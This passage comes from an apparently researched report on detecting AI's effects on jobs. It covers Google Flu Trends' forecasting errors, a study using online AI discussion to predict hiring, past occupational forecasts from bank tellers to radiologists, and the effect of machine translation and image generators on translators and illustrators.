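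Ginsberg and colleagues had feared that panic among healthy people would make the estimates too high, but the estimates were too low. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that people had searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Searches about complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the model's search volume. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the epidemic closely. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they fall ill in warm weather, and that the new virus's complications may have played a part.

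The model's correlation with CDC's figures was 0.91 from March to December 2009, but only 0.29 in the first wave. The autumn wave was much larger and dominated the overall correlation. An indicator can therefore have a high correlation over a year and still fail in the few weeks when a warning would have been most useful.

In September 2009 Google introduced a new model with about 160 terms, most of them more directly about flu. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. Olson and colleagues separated the periods used to build each model from those in which it ran live. Nationally, the original model explained 91% of the variation in the building period and 64% afterwards, while the new model explained 94% and 73%. For New York, the original model explained 89% in the building period and 3% afterwards.

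### Two years of overestimates

The new model then failed in the other direction. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that influenza-like illness accounted for 10.6% of visits, against CDC's 6.1%. Olson and colleagues also found that in both seasons the model crossed their epidemic threshold eight weeks before the clinics' data did. A model that estimates too high will cross any threshold early, so the dates alone are not evidence that Google was giving two months' warning.

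Google's engineers blamed the overestimate on news coverage of the severe 2012–13 season, which they thought had led healthy people to search for flu. They changed the model to dampen sudden spikes linked to the media. Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage was the cause, because Google's estimate had already been about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, before the heavy coverage. The model had also done relatively well during the swine flu pandemic, when coverage was intense. After the change, the estimated peak for 2013–14 was still about 30% too high.

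Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible for the model's errors. If a search engine starts suggesting flu remedies to everyone who types "flu", searches for remedies will rise even if no more people are ill. Engineers change such features to improve the product, and may not know that a disease model depends on them. The public could not easily check what had happened because Google did not disclose enough about the model. One file that Google labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's estimates instead. Lazer and colleagues could confirm this only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive.

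They also criticized the engineers for not using CDC's earlier reports. Google's errors persisted from week to week, so an error two weeks ago was evidence about the error now. Lazer and colleagues built a model that combined Google's current estimate with CDC's older figures, Google's recent errors and the time of year. In the thirty weeks after Google's 2013 update, the average errors, in percentage points, were:

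| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.211 |
| Older CDC figures and time of year | 0.233 |
| Google and CDC combined | 0.085 |

Thirty weeks were too few for the national differences to be statistically significant, but the combined model's improvement across the regions was significant. Google's search data therefore contained useful information, most useful to someone who also had the slower official figures. CDC's head of flu surveillance told Nature in 2013 that she looked at Google Flu Trends all the time, along with the traditional systems. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, and a company could likewise discontinue any other indicator it owns.

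### Online discussion as a predictor of jobs

*Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to Google Flu Trends for AI and work. It reported that online discussion preceded labor market shifts by one to seven months. If the result is right, it is more valuable than a faster estimate of the present, because it would give people time to act.

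Cao and colleagues counted Reddit posts and news articles about uses of language models, grouped by the users' occupation. They compared these counts with Indeed's index of job postings and with about 4 million LinkedIn profiles. From the profiles they calculated how long people stayed in jobs, how long they were out of work, and the net change in each occupation, which is the number of people starting jobs minus the number leaving, divided by the number employed. The main analysis covers 13 occupational groups from June 2022 to June 2024.

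Their main method is a Granger causality test, which despite its name is a test of prediction. Let *Y* be job postings in some occupation and *X* the amount of discussion. The test fits

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + Σ βᵢ*Y*ₜ₋ᵢ + Σ γᵢ*X*ₜ₋ᵢ + *u*ₜ,

where *i* runs from one month back to the longest lag and *u* is the error, and asks whether the fit is significantly worse without the γ terms. If it is, past discussion helps to predict postings beyond what past postings already reveal. The test does not establish whether more discussion comes before more jobs or fewer.

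Discussion predicted healthcare postings one month ahead, computing postings five months ahead and arts postings about seven months ahead. For net hiring, most of the significant lags were between one and three months. Cao and colleagues also forecast months they had not used to fit the model, and adding discussion improved some of these forecasts. Reddit helped in more occupations than the news did.

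Cao and colleagues had a better reason for choosing their predictor than Google had for its search terms, since workers may well discuss a tool before employers change their hiring. But they had much less data. A test with seven lags estimates 15 coefficients from at most 25 months of data. Testing 13 occupations, two sources, four outcomes and seven lags also produces up to 728 results. If discussion predicted nothing, about 36 of these would still pass the usual 5% threshold, and Cao and colleagues describe no correction for this. Their results for job postings in education are also inconsistent, with a lag of seven months on Reddit in the detailed results but within one month in the summary.

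The forecasts for unused months are stronger evidence, but they have the same limitation as Google's test on the winter of 2007–08. Each forecast used only ten months of data, and all come from a single episode, in which ChatGPT appeared, discussion of AI surged and job postings fell after interest rates rose. Many things that became more popular in those two years might have seemed to predict the drop in postings.

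The other problems with Google Flu Trends could also recur. A product launch produces many articles about programmers whether or not anyone is hiring them. Reddit also changes. In June 2023, in the middle of the study period, thousands of its forums closed temporarily to protest new charges for access to its data. People may also stop discussing AI at work once it is routine, just when it is having its largest effect on jobs.

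Two tests would help settle whether the signal is real. The first is to repeat the analysis with a topic that also became more popular after 2022 but has nothing to do with work. If that topic predicts job postings equally well, discussion of AI probably tracks them only by coincidence, as searches for "high school basketball" tracked flu. The second is to fix the lags and coefficients at their June 2024 values and forecast job postings for the more than two years since then, using only the data available at the time. Forecasts that include discussion of AI would have to be more accurate than forecasts from past job postings alone. Google Flu Trends did poorly on the same kind of comparison, against forecasts from old CDC reports.

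## Earlier warnings about occupations: bank tellers, offshoring and radiologists

People predicted the end of particular occupations long before ChatGPT, and several of those predictions are now old enough to check. Some warned of losses that never came. In other cases, an occupation looked safe for decades and then shrank, or disappeared and the wider labour market absorbed the loss.

### Bank tellers

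US banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The machines paid out money and accepted deposits, which had been most of a bank teller's work. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents for a machine and $1.07 for a teller. Yet between 1985 and 2002, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 while the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015).

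The economist James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Bessen explains that this made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other products.

If a technology removes a share *r* of the labour needed for each unit of output, employment holds up only if output grows by a factor of

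1 / (1 − *r*).

Going from 20 tellers per urban branch to 13 is a 35% reduction, so the number of branches had to increase by 54% to keep every teller employed. It increased by 43%, which implies about 7% fewer urban tellers, so the small national increase must have come partly from other places or years. Bessen notes that power looms eliminated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, so output had to rise fiftyfold to keep every weaver employed. Factory weaving jobs nevertheless increased during the 19th century because demand for cloth was very elastic, meaning that it grew strongly when the price fell. A similar question is whether demand for software is elastic enough to protect programmers' jobs.

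Oks quotes the economist David Autor, who points out that deregulation, as well as cash machines, allowed banks to open more branches. Deregulation may therefore have hidden a loss of teller jobs to the machines, whereas confounders are usually raised as alternative explanations for job losses.

The number of tellers then fell by about 44%, from 607,960 in 2007 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) to 339,200 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Tellers*), although the two counts are not exactly comparable. Most of the decline in full-time tellers came after 2010. FRED's *Employed full time* gives 342,000 in 2007, 332,000 in 2010 and 183,000 in 2025. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings for tellers had dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, and employment by nearly 30%.

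Oks blames the smartphone for the fall in teller jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps gave customers little reason to visit a branch. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. The fall was mostly in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first, which supports Oks's explanation. However, over two-fifths of the fall in full-time tellers since 2007 came between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic also kept customers away.

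Politicians have used tellers to argue both sides. In 2011 Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of technology replacing workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) contrasted his remark with Bessen's data. More recently J. D. Vance told the New York Times that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. Oks calls this wrong, but it may be literally true. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number in 1970 at just under 300,000, below the 2025 count. Vance's comparison is still misleading because it leaves out the rise to about 600,000 and the collapse that followed.

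Someone watching teller employment for signs of automation would have seen no lasting decline for about forty years. They could reasonably have concluded that cash machines were harmless to tellers, but not that the occupation was safe from the next technology.

### Jobs that could move abroad

By the mid-2000s, cheap communications had made it possible to do a lot of American office work from India or the Philippines. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily the work could move. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He said he was not estimating how many would actually move.

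Further research supported the estimate. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed households and classified each job in several ways, using both workers' own answers and professional coders. Every method classified roughly 25% of jobs as offshorable, and the three they preferred agreed on 70% to 80% of jobs. This agreement was good evidence about which jobs could move, but no evidence that employers would move them, because all the methods measured feasibility.

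Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* tested Blinder's list against changes in employment from 2002 to 2005, which was much too early to judge a claim about the next decade or two. In 2019 Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelance platform Upwork, ran a fairer test with more years of data. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a New York Times summary of the results. Of 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 gained jobs over the decade and 11 lost them. The 26 occupations together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while the next most offshorable group gained more than 1.5 million. The number of data-entry workers fell, but the number of actuaries grew.

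Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), a later edition of Ozimek's study, reports that the jobs Blinder rated most at risk were not associated with greater job loss but were increasingly associated with remote work. Blinder had correctly identified jobs that people could do from a distance, but employers often let Americans do them from home. Upwork, which employed Ozimek, sells remote work and so had an interest in this conclusion, though others can check his employment counts.

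The test rules out a collapse, but it cannot show that little work moved abroad. An occupation that grew by 10% might have grown by 20% if no employer had sent work abroad. Offshoring also still confounds efforts to track AI's effects, because companies can often give a language model the same work that they can send abroad as a file.

### The 47% figure

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which became famous for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computerisation. They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on official descriptions of the skills each occupation requires, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.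 Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of workers.

The figure is therefore the share of workers in occupations above a chosen threshold, and it would change with a different threshold. Frey and Osborne said that they were not estimating how many jobs would be automated, but many readers still took the figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs were about to disappear. Bessen objected in 2015 that jobs do not necessarily disappear when computers can do some of an occupation's tasks.

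The scores did contain useful information, however. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, compared them with the change in each occupation's employment between 2013 and 2019. The regression coefficient was −0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. Because employment is in logarithms, this means that an occupation with a probability of 1 ended the period with about 18% fewer jobs than it would have had with a probability of 0. The result was similar for the 171 occupations that had been growing before 2013, so the relationship was not simply due to occupations already in decline.

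Frey and Osborne thus ranked occupations better than Blinder did, although their number forecast job losses no better than his. Exposure scores may be a sensible way to choose which occupations to watch, but they are a poor guide to how far employment in them will fall.

Even the ranking depended on what computers seemed likely to learn. Frey and Osborne treated originality as an obstacle to automation, and their model gave writers and software developers only about a 4% chance of being automatable. Someone who chose occupations to track from the top of the 2013 list would have included telemarketers but missed writing and software development, two of the sectors that AI entered first, through language models.

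### Radiologists

The best-known false alarm about AI concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In November 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Even Bessen, who was generally sceptical about mass unemployment, had written a year earlier that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist.

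The ten years ended last month, and the occupation had grown. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology were offering a record 1,208 places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. US regulators had by then approved more than 700 AI tools for radiology. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models in its radiology department and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

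Hinton mistakenly treated one task as the whole job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and other doctors, supervised scans and taught. If AI had halved the time spent on interpretation, it would have saved 18% of a radiologist's working time. By the formula above, a 22% increase in demand would have been enough to keep all of them employed. Liability and insurance rules also usually require a doctor to sign the report, even when the software is accurate.

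Radiologists in the US train for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had followed Hinton's advice and closed in 2016, they would have produced no new radiologists from about 2021, making an existing shortage worse.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This could be an excuse, since a forecast without a date can't be proved wrong. But tellers also prospered for decades before they declined, so ten good years for radiologists don't show that he was wrong about the direction. For radiologists, the equivalent of the banking app would be software that is allowed to issue a report without a doctor's signature. The share of scans reported this way would probably be a better warning than the number of radiologists, which may keep rising until the rules change.

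### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. A warning that this occupation was about to collapse would have been correct.

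AT&T converted the network city by city, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had just switched with similar cities that had not. They focused on 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of the age group's employment, but turnover was so high that the change may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the largest cohorts.

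Even so, young women in those cities were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages had fallen much, though wage data from the period are limited.

The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records to family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch so they could follow women whose surnames changed when they married. They compared operators with very similar working women, and with operators in cities that had not converted. Ten years later, operators from the converted cities were less likely to have the same job and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying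 occupations.

The collapse of telephone operation would have been a false alarm if taken as a signal of broad disruption. But someone who watched only the employment rate of young women would have missed the harm to existing operators. A tracker needs to measure employment both in the occupation and in the wider group, and should follow people who leave the occupation as well as count those who remain.

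Displaced workers may not always find other jobs. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression. AI could also leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into, because it can help with customer calls, typing and filing, whereas mechanical switches only connected calls and left typing and filing to people. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone switching directly affected a much smaller share of workers than AI might. They also argue that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today are likely to.

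### Why pay can rise in a dying occupation

Pay can rise in an occupation that is about to decline, so falling pay may not be an early warning. Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, received a raise before motor trucks replaced them. Cavounidis and colleagues explain this by looking at who is willing to enter an occupation that may soon disappear.

Suppose a career has two periods, and other jobs pay $100 in each. Teamsters also earn $100, until people realise that there is a one in four chance that trucks will arrive before the second period and cut teamsters' pay to $60. Ignoring interest, a young person will become a teamster only if the wage *w* satisfies

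*w* + 0.75*w* + 0.25 × 60 ≥ 200,

which requires about $106. Young people therefore stay away until a shortage of teamsters pushes the wage up to that level. An older person with only one period left to work would accept $100, so a wage of $106 is attractive. The number of teamsters falls, their pay rises and their average age increases, all before trucks have reduced the demand for wagons. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra pay an obsolescence rent.

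The history roughly fits. In 1910 the US had about 10,000 registered trucks and 421,983 teamsters. By 1920 it had over a million trucks, but still 350,657 teamsters. In the 1920s the number of teamsters halved, to 177,815. Men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the next ten years at only about two-thirds the rate of men who were 20 in 1900, while the oldest men became more likely to enter the occupation.

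The pay data are weaker, consisting of union rates in five cities from 1913 onward. Teamsters' pay relative to other workers was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913–16, but the difference was only marginally significant. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8% in a single year. The First World War could also have increased demand for teamsters. Cavounidis and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole rise, because rail freight was about the same in 1920 as in 1916.

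The dressmaking and hatmaking workforces also aged before they shrank. From 1900 to 1910, as department stores began selling ready-made clothes, these trades were still growing, but young women were already less likely to work in them. According to NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), employment fell by half in the 1910s and by another third by 1930.

The age of new entrants may therefore give several years' warning, and pay can help explain why it changes. The number of young workers should fall in either case, but their pay should fall if employers no longer want beginners and rise if beginners are avoiding the occupation. Radiology fits neither pattern, since pay rose while training places reached a record, and high demand is the simpler explanation.

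An ageing workforce shows what people expect, and they may be wrong, as Cavounidis himself says in *The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job* (MacLellan, 2024). American truck drivers have been getting older for years, possibly because young people expect self-driving trucks, which Cavounidis and colleagues say have seemed "five years away" for a decade. MacLellan also reports Cavounidis saying that there would be no obsolescence rent if AI took jobs very rapidly, because workers would have no time to react.

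### Four errors

Most of these mistakes are of four types, and in each case a particular kind of data would have helped.

| Error | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Taking exposure for use | Reading Blinder's estimate, or the 47% figure, as a forecast of job losses | How many employers have actually moved or automated the work |
| Taking a task for a job | Expecting image analysis to replace radiologists | How workers divide their time, and who must approve the result |
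| Ignoring demand | Expecting cash machines to eliminate tellers | The amount of output, such as branches, scans or yards of cloth |
| Using the wrong time horizon | Judging offshoring by 2005, or assuming around 2010 that tellers were safe | The outcome on a date fixed in advance, and again later |

The first three errors usually make people overestimate losses. Errors about timing can also falsely reassure people, and they are the hardest to avoid. A 1918 Scientific American article estimated that the war had brought forward the adoption of trucks by perhaps twenty years, which nobody could have predicted in 1910.

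Telephone operators do not fit in the table, because a warning about them would have been right about the technology, the job and the timing. It would have been wrong only as a prediction about other workers. Data on the typists and secretaries whom other employers were hiring could have prevented that error, but better data on the operators could not.

These cases cannot show how often such warnings are right. People remember tellers and radiologists because the outcomes were surprising, and they rarely discuss occupations that declined as predicted. The comparison of Frey and Osborne's scores with later employment is more informative on this question because it covers hundreds of occupations that were not selected for their outcomes.

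## Translation

Translators have competed with AI for longer than almost any other profession. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47% estimate, traces machine translation back to an IBM experiment in 1954. Optimism and research funding fell after an influential 1966 report questioned whether the technology was feasible. Google Translate launched in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010, which brought it into everyday use. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) dates neural translation tools, which produce much more fluent text, to 2016 and generative AI tools to 2022. The two technologies are closely related, since Google first used the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, for translation (Understanding AI, *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, 2023).

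### From translating to correcting

Many freelance translators get their work from agencies, which used to send them a text and pay by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles. Translators in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) say that agencies now run the text through translation software first, then send them the original with the machine's draft and pay a lower rate for checking and correcting the draft. The industry calls this machine-translation post-editing. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) described it as the de facto standard three years before ChatGPT.

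If an agency cuts its rate by a share *c*, a translator has to work 1 / (1 − *c*) times as fast to earn the same per hour:

| Work | Change in price | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech television subtitles, one large agency | $5 to $1.50 per minute of video | 3.3 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts in Spanish, English and Estonian | About 50% less per word | 2 times |
| Typical price to clients in 2023 | About 40% less | 1.7 times |

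The first two rows come from translators the Financial Times interviewed, and the third from an industry analyst quoted by Understanding AI. The analyst expected that translators would process more words per hour and might eventually earn more. But a translator in Taiwan told the Financial Times that careful post-editing was two or three times harder than translating, because the translator has to examine both texts at once. Both could be right, since someone who checks less carefully can work much faster. Many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people are taking their place.

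Some agencies have stopped paying anyone to check the machine's draft. In China, nearly 30% of translation tasks involve no human work and about 40% use post-editing, according to industry figures in 樊's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) reports that an agency owner charged 350–500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end work in 2017, while 150–200 yuan is now common. This comparison overstates the fall in rates because only the 2017 figure is for high-end work, but agencies have also repeatedly cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time since 2024.

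### The jobs that never appeared

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examined whether Google Translate had reduced translators' employment in the US. The study compared 695 local labour markets after 2010, using local interest in Google Translate to measure adoption. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

This comparison alone can't show that the app was responsible. If a city's exporters are struggling, they may cut their translation budgets and use the free app instead, which would make the app look more harmful than it was. An influx of immigrants may increase demand for both the app and translators, which would hide some of the harm.

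Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes people in some areas use the app more but has no other connection with translators' jobs. The method uses only the differences in adoption that the instrument predicts. Researchers can check in the data whether the instrument changes adoption, but they have to rely mostly on argument to show that it has no other connection with jobs. Fast mobile internet, for example, would be a poor instrument because it also makes it easier to hire a translator in another city. The instrumental variable analysis supported the negative relationship, as did a series of placebo regressions, which repeat an analysis where the supposed cause should have no effect.

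Frey estimates that employers created about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they would have without machine translation. Counting layoffs would miss this loss because the jobs never existed. In official figures, the number of interpreters and translators rose 34%, from 58,400 in 2010 to 78,300 in 2023. Adding 28,000 to the 2023 total would make the rise 82%, so the estimate implies that the occupation would otherwise have grown very quickly.

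Comparing high-adoption areas with low-adoption areas may also understate the effect, because adoption in one area can reduce work in another. If a company in Chicago uses the app instead of hiring a translator in Denver, Denver loses work even if nobody there has started using it.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes also studied job advertisements in other occupations. Areas that used machine translation heavily had fewer advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the decline was smaller in IT and engineering. Machine translation therefore affected workers other than translators, but by reducing demand for one skill. For example, an employer may still need a receptionist but no longer need one who is bilingual.

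### Employment and pay

The Financial Times found that growth in the number of US interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and that their pay relative to the average peaked around then. Their number has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average.

Those figures cover employees only. The figures behind the government's employment projections also include the self-employed, who held 32% of these jobs in 2023, and the trend they show is less alarming. The trade publication Slator reported 68,200 jobs in 2016, and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives 75,300 for 2024. This 10% increase is close to the 10.9% growth in total US employment from 2015 to 2025 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). By this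 count, translators' share of employment has hardly changed since 2016, although the number of jobs fell by 3,000 between 2023 and 2024.

A third count, from Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, gives 82,682 people in 2024, with a margin of error of about 3,700 for men and 6,000 for women. If those errors are independent, the total could be wrong by about 7,100, or almost 9%, so a 5% fall in one year could easily be noise.

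The size of the fall in pay also depends on the measure. Understanding AI calculated that translators' median income fell by 8% after inflation between 2010 and 2021. According to Slator's figures, it was 25% above the median for all workers in 2016 and still 21% above it in 2024. The Financial Times compares pay with an average, which a few very high earners can raise without changing the median. Translators are worse off by both measures, but the official medians alone would have caused little alarm.

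The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its employment forecast for translators years after their rates had started falling, so a downgrade of this kind is a lagging indicator. In 2018 the BLS expected 18% growth between 2016 and 2026, to 80,300 jobs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cited a later BLS forecast of rapid growth as evidence that better translation tools need not reduce employment. The BLS now expects 2% growth between 2024 and 2034. It assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its projections are unlikely to be reasonable if progress is much faster.

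### Surveys and large employers

European businesses report much sharper changes. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* had 1,322 participants, including 179 language companies and 654 freelancers. Half of the companies said their revenue had fallen in 2024, by 19% on average, while 18% reported an increase. Staff numbers fell at 39% of companies and rose at 11%. Among freelancers, 23% were considering quitting freelance work. Three-quarters of the companies blamed structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology.

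ELIS Research warns that these answers are opinions and that the survey underrepresents large companies, which were doing better. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, European translators again reported less work in the 2026 edition, although business in entertainment, arts and culture had picked up. Bowker and Rodrigues also surveyed Quebec translators in late 2025 and found that 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 18% were undecided. Only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed that survey, and worried translators may have been more likely to answer.

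The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the federal Translation Bureau, Canada's largest employer of translators, plans to cut 339 jobs over five years, about a quarter of its staff. The bureau attributes the plan to "an overall drop" in demand, and says departments are using free online tools or buying their own AI systems. This is better evidence about the cause than most announcements of job cuts provide, because the bureau describes what its customers are doing instead, though tight budgets could also be part of the reason. The bureau will make the cuts by not replacing people who leave, about 5% of its staff a year, and says the final number depends on demand.

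Beginners are having particular difficulty. 虎嗅网 reports that clients in China now want translators with years of experience, while the cheap, simple jobs that used to provide that experience have largely gone. Of the 48 respondents in Quebec who could supervise trainees, 23 had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the world's best-known translation schools, will close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Translators' rates have fallen, whereas teamsters' pay seems to have risen when young people avoided that work. This suggests that weak demand for beginners matters more in translation than beginners' reluctance to enter.

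Work that the statistics leave out may offset some losses. 樊 reports that China's translation industry shrank in 2025, but that the figures exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people working in translation still rose by 0.9%. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) similarly describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy.

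### Interpreters

US statistics combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech. If half of 75,000 workers were translators and half were interpreters, a 20% fall in translators and a 20% rise in interpreters would leave the total unchanged. The number of translators could therefore have fallen since 2010 even though the combined total grew.

Interpreters have probably done better than translators so far. ELIS Research cites reports that companies specialising in voice services, such as interpreting, are thriving. In China, 73% of buyers of language services wanted in-person interpreting, compared with 60% who wanted written translation. The BLS expects video relay services to sustain demand for American Sign Language interpreters. An interpreter in a hospital or a negotiation has to respond at once and can ask what someone meant. Clients may also not want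 confidential speech to pass through software.

AI has nevertheless begun to affect interpreting. Cheap AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at smaller events in China and reduced interpreting orders by at least 20%, according to 虎嗅网. But the agency owner who described the fall in translation rates now charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for the best medical interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017. The pandemic had already halved her company's income by stopping in-person meetings, so a simple comparison with 2019 would exaggerate AI's effect.

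Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that US employees of LanguageLine Solutions describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout as the company introduces AI. Translators also complained about their working conditions as post-editing spread, but interpreters may not follow the same path. Separate statistics for the two groups would make interpreters a useful comparison for translators, because their skills are similar but AI reached translators much earlier.

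### Translation and the five tests

Translation clearly passes the test of early arrival but only partly passes that of fast adjustment. An agency can cut its rates within weeks, but headcount took about ten years to fall, even by the Financial Times' count.

The available data are poor. Official figures are annual, combine translators with interpreters, and often omit freelancers, who are the first to lose work. Agencies know what they pay per word, but no public series records those rates. A monthly index of rates for the same language pair and type of text would be much more useful than another count of translators.

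The evidence that AI caused changes in translation work is unusually good for the period after 2010. Besides the comparison of local labour markets, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a separate study which found that Google Translate reduced ordinary translation transactions on freelance sites by 13–20%. But this evidence became available more than ten years after the app's release. For the years since 2020, it is harder to separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic and cuts in public spending.

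Translation did worst on whether its experience carried over to other sectors, at least until 2022.

### Whether 2010 was a warning

Anyone who noticed the slower growth and weaker pay in 2012 and predicted broad disruption within ten years would have raised a false alarm. Most other occupations did not follow, and total US employment kept growing. Google Translate could only translate, so it posed little threat to accountants or copywriters. Even interpreters, whose work is closest to translation, saw no comparable decline.

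The slowdown may not even have predicted translators' own losses. Much better software arrived in 2016 and again in 2022, and those tools, rather than a delayed effect of the app, could have caused the later fall in headcount. The number of bank tellers similarly fell only after a second technology arrived.

The same record also reassured people too much. In 2023 Understanding AI concluded from translators' experience that workers in other occupations need not fear losing their jobs overnight, because losses would probably take decades. But the number of employed translators was already falling, by the Financial Times' count.

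Translation arguably showed the pattern correctly and left only the timing unclear. Software that was worse than a human translator first slowed the growth of new work and pushed down pay. It then took over the first draft, left fewer openings for beginners and finally reduced headcount. Programming may be following the same order, since Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical hiring without increasing departures. The long delay might also have been specific to the earlier technology, because Google Translate served one occupation, while companies can now use the same language model for translation, programming and customer support.

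This argument is persuasive about what to measure. Someone who had learned from translation to watch pay and hiring rather than layoffs would have been well prepared for Raymond and Dillon's result. The argument is weaker as a forecast because it gives no date. The pattern may also depend on which part of a job AI takes over. The Financial Times contrasts translators, who have lost the creative part of their work and kept the checking, with experienced software developers, who write less code by hand but still decide what to build. It also notes that few jobs so closely resemble how a language model works, which could make translators a special case.

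Interpreting would be a good test of the pattern, now that AI can handle speech. If translation is a reliable guide, interpreters' rates for routine work should fall first, followed by openings for beginners and then headcount. The pattern fails this test if interpreters use AI widely but rates and hiring don't fall.

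## Illustration

Illustrators had much less warning of AI than translators. On October 3, 2022, the US company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which made pictures in the style of Japanese comics and animation for as little as $10 a month. In November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, the largest site for this kind of art, were AI-generated, as Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) report in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*

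Official statistics are a poor guide to what happened to illustrators next. Many are self-employed, so surveys of employers miss them. Their commissions are often small and private, and a client who generates a picture instead of ordering one leaves no record of the lost commission. The US occupational classification also groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, and puts many other people who draw for a living under graphic design or animation. Most of the useful evidence comes from websites where artists post or sell their work.

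### Uploads and bookmarks on Pixiv

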